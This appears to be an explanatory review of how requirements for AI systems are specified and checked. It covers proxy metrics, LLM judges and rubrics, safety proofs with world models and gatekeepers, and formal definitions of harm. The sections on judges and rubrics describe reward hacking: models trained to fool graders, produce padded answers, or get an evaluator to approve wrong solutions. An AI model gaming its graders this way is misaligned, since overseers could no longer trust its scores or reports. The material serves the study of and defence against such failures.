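Meek and colleagues also tried translating back. One model turned the Lean statement into English without seeing the source, and a second model compared the two English versions. The two methods gave the same verdict on 73% to 78% of the statements. Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the first judge's verdicts from the project with the 42% rate. They agreed with 18 and thought the other two were too harsh, so the 42% rate may be somewhat high. The 25% figure is harder to interpret because the source text for most statements in that project was the agents' own description rather than the textbook.

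### When the intent is vague

People can often recognise a bad answer without being able to define a good one, so known examples are useful even when the intent is vague. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading answers, that language models wrote for questions the available evidence cannot settle. An honest answer to such a question has to admit that it cannot be settled. Under one rubric, an answer that gave a probability of 0.0% earned 64 points more than the honest answer. The researchers tested a pixel ball in much the same way when they altered digits by hand until people read them differently.

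Other parts of the method carry over less well. Nobody has a correct program for "these sentences mean the same", so a verifier can't search for inputs on which the specification rejects a correct program's output. Mutants are harder to make, because changing a word in a good summary may leave it just as good, and a person has to decide whether it has. Borderline examples have no agreed verdict, so they can't count for or against a specification.

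Suppose that the buyers of the similarity model propose a proxy specification: two sentences mean the same if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above some threshold. They collect three pairs:

| Pair | People's verdict | Similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "The meeting is at noon" / "We meet at 12" | same | 0.88 |
| "Take 5 mg daily" / "Take 50 mg daily" | different | 0.97 |
| "Someone is grating a carrot" / "A woman is grating an orange food" | disputed | 0.91 |

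No threshold gives the right verdict on both of the first two pairs, because any threshold that accepts 0.88 also accepts 0.97. These two clear examples are enough to show that the buyers need a different measure, even if they haven't resolved the third pair.

Translating a formal specification back into plain language may work even better for vague requirements than for theorems. A buyer who can't read the formula could still object to "this rule treats two prescriptions as equivalent if most of their words match."

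### A metric is a proxy for a construct

Measurement theory describes the gap more generally. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) draws its account of the theory from Jacobs and Wallach (2021). A requirement such as "fair" or "robust" is a construct, a theoretical idea that nobody can observe directly. A metric measures something observable, such as accuracy on blurred images, and people use it as a proxy to infer the construct. That inference rests on assumptions about which observable things matter and how they relate to the construct, and any of these assumptions can be false.

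Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement supports conclusions about the construct. No single test can establish it, so people have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence. For the similarity score, they might ask:

- Do the test pairs include prescriptions and contracts, or only photo captions?
- Does the score agree with a measure that someone built independently?
- Does it stay the same when only the length or style of the sentences changes?
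- Does it predict anything the buyers care about, such as how often users report a bad match?

A good correlation with human ratings is not enough to fully answer any of these questions. For example, a score that mostly counts shared words could correlate well with ratings of captions but fail on prescriptions.

Roth and colleagues surveyed how often researchers make such an argument. They searched major AI conferences and journals from 2018 to mid-2023, found 442 relevant papers, and analysed 74 of the most cited. Each paper measures a requirement such as fairness or robustness as well as performance on the main task.

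| What the papers did | Number of papers (of 74) |
|---|---|
| tried to improve the metric as well as measure it | 62 |
| discussed the scope or limits of the metric or method | 30 |
| discussed how developers should or shouldn't use it | 15 |
| did not check for specification overfitting | 26 |

Specification overfitting occurs when improving one metric worsens performance on the main task or another requirement. The extreme case is a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label. Most of the papers also report accuracy, which would expose this failure, but average accuracy can hide a loss on rare cases. Only one paper gave developers a concrete procedure for using its metric.

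The law can add to the pressure to optimise a metric. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that complies with an official technical standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, though others can challenge the presumption. Roth and colleagues think the Act implicitly assumes that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that adjusting a system to pass on these metrics will not harm its overall performance.

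### How training can spoil a good proxy

A proxy can agree with people on almost every ordinary output and still fail once developers train a system to satisfy it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the grader overrates a rare kind of bad answer, training makes that kind more common too.

Suppose that at first 29% of a model's answers are good, 70% are poor, and 1% are tricks, which are bad answers that fool the judge. The judge gives good answers 0.8, poor ones 0.4 and tricks 1.0. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its score and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

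| Round | Good | Poor | Tricks | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 70% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 85% | 6% | 9% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 76% | 0.2% | 24% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.95 |

For the first few rounds, the judge is a useful guide, and the share of good answers nearly triples. Later, the score rises further only if the system produces more answers that trick the judge. The judge's average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number would think the system was steadily improving.

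A calibration set collected at round 0 gives little warning. The judge ranks 99% of those answers correctly, and a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no tricks. The statistical guarantees for LLM judges also no longer apply once training has changed the outputs.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect with a simple equation:

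```
judge's score  =  true quality  +  bias  +  noise
```

The bias might be a preference for long or flattering answers. In this account, reward hacking occurs when training raises the score by increasing the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls.

### Experiments with judges and rubrics

In 2023, Gao and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. As training continued, the language model's score from a second, "gold" reward model rose and then fell. Because the gold model stood in for people, the experiment measured a growing difference between two approximations of human preference.

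Developers have since turned to rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. People can inspect the criteria because they are written in plain language, but the rubric is still a proxy for what was meant.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to a separate set of medical questions with both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

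The stronger judge may be wrong too, but a constant bias in either judge would only shift its curve up or down, not make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes, so they also looked at the answers and found that they had become more like templates.

A mismatch like this can arise because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To study the judge, they measured how many of the criteria it had newly credited since the previous check a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

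| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medical) | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on most criteria, but by the end most of the new credits it gave were wrong by the panel's standard. The starting figures of 39% and 63% probably overstate the early problem, because criteria whose verdict has just changed are likely to include ones that the judge marks inconsistently. The rise from those figures is better evidence. The judge typically erred by crediting a criterion that asked for two things when the answer contained only one, or by crediting a claim that the answer never stated.

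Even with the better judge, the rubric remained incomplete. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges assessing overall quality without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is that most criteria reward the presence of some item, so adding claims raises the score. In the terms used for programs, such a rubric is too weak because it accepts a long answer with errors that no criterion forbids.

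### What the countermeasures achieve

Using a stronger judge helps with the judge's mistakes, but it costs more. The one Yang and colleagues used was 20 times as expensive as the judge they trained against.

The paper's proposed remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on satisfying any one of them. Late in training, this raised scores from the stronger judge by up to 3 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science questions. It reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the 8-billion-parameter model still lost 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, which averaged at most 57.4% late in training.

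To know when to stop training, a developer needs a signal other than the training judge's score. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. However, the panel also used the rubric, so this signal can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

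*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins, which is closer to the tests for program specifications. It also lists earlier remedies, such as combining several reward models so that a trick has to work on all of them, though this helps less if the models share a bias.

Another option is to include some cases where the right answer is known. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned reasoning tasks using rewards based on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. Late in training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

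Those tasks had answers someone could look up. For a summary or a piece of medical advice, the nearest equivalent to looking up the answer is to have people judge samples of the model's current outputs during training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists a growing gap between rubric scores and human preferences among the possible warning signs. Detecting that gap requires new human labels, because labels collected before training apply to answers the model may no longer produce.

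## Can "harm" be specified well enough for a safety proof?

People can grade a summary by reading it, but harm is harder to judge because it lies in an output's consequences, which may appear much later and depend on facts that aren't in the output. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless want developers of the most dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, with quantitative safety guarantees.

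Their design has three parts. A world model predicts what the AI system's outputs would do. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or at least limits the probability that it doesn't. With W for the world model, one such guarantee would be:

```
{ s is a situation that W covers }
a ← f(s)
{ probability of harm after a, according to W  ≤  agreed limit }
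```

Like the emergency-braking requirement, this postcondition constrains what happens in the world and not just the model's output. The verifier can also check each proposed action separately, even if f is far too large to verify as a whole. A program called a gatekeeper would let an action through only if it came with a valid proof.

### From human judges to a complete definition

The triple is usable only if "harm" has a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples in the last column come from other work.

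| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – |
| 1 | a pool of people evaluates the system | driving examiners |
| 2 | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | an LLM judge with a rubric |
| 3 | hand-written formal limits on properties that are fairly easy to state | the aircraft properties |
| 4 | logic at the top level, with neural networks that recognise human concepts | a stop-sign specification network |
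| 5 | parts that an AI writes and people audit | Codex's postconditions, if people audited every part |
| 6 | hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | none yet |
| 7 | everything people might want, in every context | none yet |

A chatbot that must never give harmful advice shows why the higher levels are difficult. Advice to exercise more may help one reader but injure another with a heart condition, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. "Harm" also has borderline cases, and a proxy for it may fail, as rubrics do, once a system optimises against it.

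One way to obtain a specification is to learn it from people's choices, but even unlimited data usually leaves several possible explanations of those choices. Somebody who always takes the lift may dislike stairs or be in a hurry. A learned specification is also hard to inspect, and any guarantee based on it depends on how often the specification misses real harm.

Another way is to write a condition that is sufficient for safety but also excludes some safe behaviour. One such condition is that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. This is like requiring a car to detect every obstacle instead of every pedestrian. A third suggestion is to treat the AI and a person as partners in a game with a shared goal that only the person knows, so that the AI does best by asking questions and accepting correction.

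Developers could also use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. Suppose three candidate definitions of harm have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an action is harmful only under the last. The action then has a 10% chance of being harmful, so a limit of 5% would block it. Developers would still need a way to set the probabilities and the limit, and the method represents doubt about the definition without resolving it.

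### Harmful DNA

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that screens DNA and similar molecules before a machine makes them. The system should reject any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance, and accept sequences that are good for health. The world model for this example is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology".

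Critics object that nobody has such a model. Whether a new virus makes people ill depends on how its proteins interact with cells and the immune system, possibly over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) similarly objects that an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

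Defenders reply that a safety proof needs only a condition that every dangerous sequence fails, even if some harmless ones fail it too, so it doesn't have to predict the illness. For instance, a program could show that a virus can't infect people by comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and proving that no pair would let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells.

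That is a much smaller problem than simulating a body, though still beyond current methods. It also covers only part of the original specification, because a gene that helps bacteria survive antibiotics can make an infection deadly without anything entering a human cell.

A simpler design leaves the judgement to experts, who approve sequences in advance:

```
{ s is any requested sequence }
the machine receives s
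{ the machine makes s only if s is on the approved list }
```

A program can check this condition, for example by looking for a biosafety board's digital signature. The board can still make mistakes, and customers can still cause harm with an approved product. Dalrymple and colleagues include a related goal, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, among the tasks that need no complex specification. A list of forbidden sequences is less restrictive than a list of approved ones, but it permits every dangerous sequence not on it.

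The paper contains an easy version of the DNA problem and a very hard one. The reply about approved lists works for the easy version but doesn't answer the objection to the hard one.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, also objects more broadly that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time examining possible threats directly.

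Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Proofs about short periods are therefore more useful, especially if a monitor can hand control to a simple backup system when events depart from the model.

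This is a good reply about the world model, although ε is itself an estimate that no proof supplies. It doesn't help with the definition of harm. A monitor can automatically detect observations that contradict a world model, but only people's judgement can contradict a definition of harm, so a system may follow a bad definition for years without setting off any alarm.

### Comparing an action with its alternative

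Formal definitions of harm do exist. Most start from the ordinary idea that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, makes this exact with a causal model, a default action to compare against, and a utility function U that scores how good each outcome is. In simplified form:

```
harm of a  =  average of  max(0, U(outcome after default) − U(outcome after a))
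```

Both outcomes are for the same person in the same circumstances, so at least one is hypothetical. Taking the maximum with zero prevents one person's benefit from cancelling out another's harm.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease that 40 of them would survive untreated. Drug X cures half of the other 60 and has no side effects. Drug Y cures the disease in everyone but causes a fatal reaction in 30% of patients, whether or not they would have survived untreated.

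| | Survive | Saved by the drug | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Drug Y | 70 | 42 | 12 |

If survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment, the harm is 0 for drug X and 0.12 for drug Y. A specification that counted only survivors would treat the drugs as equal. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate as the share of people who do worse under the chosen action, which is 12% for drug Y.

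A clinical trial can't measure that 12%, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The trial would show 70% survival with either drug and 40% with neither. From those figures alone, each drug's harm rate could be anything from 0 to 30%. The example gives exact answers only because it specifies how each drug works. In practice, the causal model has to supply that information.

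The calculated harm also depends on the default treatment. If the hospital normally gives drug X, 70 patients would survive under the default, and drug Y would kill 30% of them. Drug Y's harm rises from 0.12 to 0.21, although the drug is the same.

### Causes and entitlements

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, asks whether the action caused the bad outcome. Simplified, their definition says that action a harms a person if both of these conditions hold:

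```
U(o) < d
a rather than a′ caused o rather than o′,  and  U(o) < U(o′)
```

Here o is the actual outcome, a′ is some other action, o′ is a better outcome, and d is a default utility, the level below which an outcome can count as harm.

Defining harm in terms of causes matters when something else would have produced the same result. Suppose one AI agent deletes a company's records, and a second agent would have deleted them a minute later. If harm means leaving someone worse off than if the agent had done nothing, the first agent did no harm, because the company would have lost the records anyway. Under a definition based on causes, the first agent can still be responsible for harm.

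In other cases, whether an action counts as harm depends on the default utility, d. Suppose a program refuses someone a grant of £1,000. If d is her present wealth, the refusal doesn't harm her, since it leaves her where she was. If the law entitles her to the grant, d should include the £1,000, and the same refusal is harmful. Beckers and colleagues take d as given, along with the utility function and the causal model, so somebody else has to judge what she is entitled to before their definition can be applied.

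Richens and colleagues object in *Counterfactual harm* that this definition counts some actions as harmful that people would not. They add that, in some settings, a stricter version nearly matches their own, but considers every possible default action and applies a cut-off. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also compares each decision with a baseline, but calculates the harm using the AI's internal model of the world. That would give "advice it believes to be harmful" an exact meaning, if someone could find out what that model is.

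Comparing actions in pairs creates a further problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, use three tuberculosis treatments to show that "less harmful than" can go round in a circle. A smaller invented example has three equally common types of patient, with outcomes scored from 1 to 3:

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
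| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Choosing B instead of A makes one type of patient worse off, while choosing A instead of B makes two types worse off, so B is less harmful than A by harm rate. Likewise, C is less harmful than B, and A is less harmful than C. No treatment can therefore satisfy the specification "never choose an option when a less harmful one is available".

Fixing a single default prevents a circular ranking, because each treatment then has one harm rate, but changing the default changes the ranking. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which never produces a circle. However, drugs X and Y have the same expected utility, and the difference between them was a reason for comparing outcomes person by person.

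These definitions may also take a lot of computation to check. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect practical cases to involve few variables. That seems reasonable for an inquiry into one accident, but a world model detailed enough to cover everything a chatbot's advice might lead to would have many more variables.

### Young's impossibility argument

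*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues that no definition of harm can be complete. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or not, and S the specification. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O before anyone consults S, and the mutual information I(O; S) is the amount by which S reduces that uncertainty. Young's theorem states that if harm is external to the specification, then I(O; S) is strictly less than H(O).

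The two quantities are related by a standard identity:

```
I(O; S)  =  H(O) − H(O | S)
```

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once S is known. It can't be negative, so the mutual information is at most the entropy of harm, with equality exactly when S determines O. For example, if the probability of harm is 50%, H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that matches O 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it captures about 0.53 bits.

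The gap is strict only if some uncertainty always remains. Young's proof sketch derives this from the premise that harm is external and so contains information that the specification lacks, but that premise assumes the conclusion. The rules of chess define checkmate independently of any program, yet a program can specify checkmate exactly and capture all of its entropy. Harm may well differ from checkmate in this respect, but not because it is external.

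A better reason is that people mean different things by "harm". Young calls this spread of meanings semantic entropy. If O were the verdict of a randomly chosen person, a specification based only on the situation couldn't always predict it, because the verdict would also depend on who was asked. But Young defines O as a function that gives each situation one classification, so for any finite set of situations, a table of O's values would be a complete specification, like the list of every image of a 7.

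Young's numerical example has the same problem. People label 1,000 medical triage scenarios, and a system's predictions capture 0.4 of the 0.8 bits of entropy in the labels. Young describes 0.8 bits as high disagreement, but the entropy would be the same if everyone agreed that the same 243 scenarios were harmful and the rest were not. The missing 0.4 bits show that this system falls short, but not whether a better one would too.

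Young proposes I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with a higher ratio meaning a better-aligned system. Three specifications show why this doesn't work, again supposing that half of all proposed actions are harmful:

| Specification | Information captured | Harmful share of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| right about 90% of harmful and 90% of harmless actions | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| blocks every harmful action and half of the harmless ones | 0.31 bits | 0% |
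| permits every harmful action and blocks every harmless one | 1 bit | 100% |

The last specification gets a perfect ratio because reversing its answers identifies exactly which actions are harmful. The middle one captures the least information but is the only one that never permits harm. A safety proof can therefore use an incomplete specification if its only flaw is being too strong, but someone would still have to show that it blocks every harmful action.

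In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) repeats that any specification of harm is incomplete, then discusses safety limits that physical mechanisms enforce regardless of what the software does.

### Proving something narrower

The largest public test of Dalrymple and colleagues' approach has moved towards properties defined without reference to harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme's 2024 plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

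According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled a planned machine-learning project because general-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Ammann, reported moving £18 million to verification tools and described timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a second funding call for systems that control physical processes and made cybersecurity its priority. A formally verified firewall is one candidate for a demonstration. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists rolling funding for cybersecurity work.

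Cybersecurity suits formal proof because many of its properties concern software alone, such as "no message reaches the control network without a valid key". According to Ammann, verified components from an earlier American defence programme withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Engineers can prove such security properties without defining harm, but the properties don't cover everything that matters. For example, a firewall can work perfectly and still let through a disastrous command from an authorised operator or an AI agent with a valid key.

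Specifying harm remains one of the programme's longer-term aims. Ammann's example specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. This baseline is reasonable for a new adviser but dangerous for a system already in charge. If a ventilator's controller does nothing, the patient dies, so almost no action it takes can be worse than the baseline. Ammann also expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over finding proofs. This is close to Hatfield-Dodds' point that the difficulty moves. The programme is funding research on how people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable.

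Another option is to keep the word "harm" but give it numerical limits. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Harm is "unacceptable" if products made with the agent cause, over their lifetime, a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

A program could apply these limits to a record of losses and injuries, but people would still have to decide which ones the products had caused. The safety case also separates harm that involves human malice from harm that doesn't, and leaves malicious use to a separate safety case. It assigns mixed cases by their "dominant cause", but notes that nobody has yet tested this rule.

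The limits also leave out harms such as loss of privacy, and they don't account for who bears a loss. A product that cost 900 families their savings of $10,000 each would stay within the $10 million limit.
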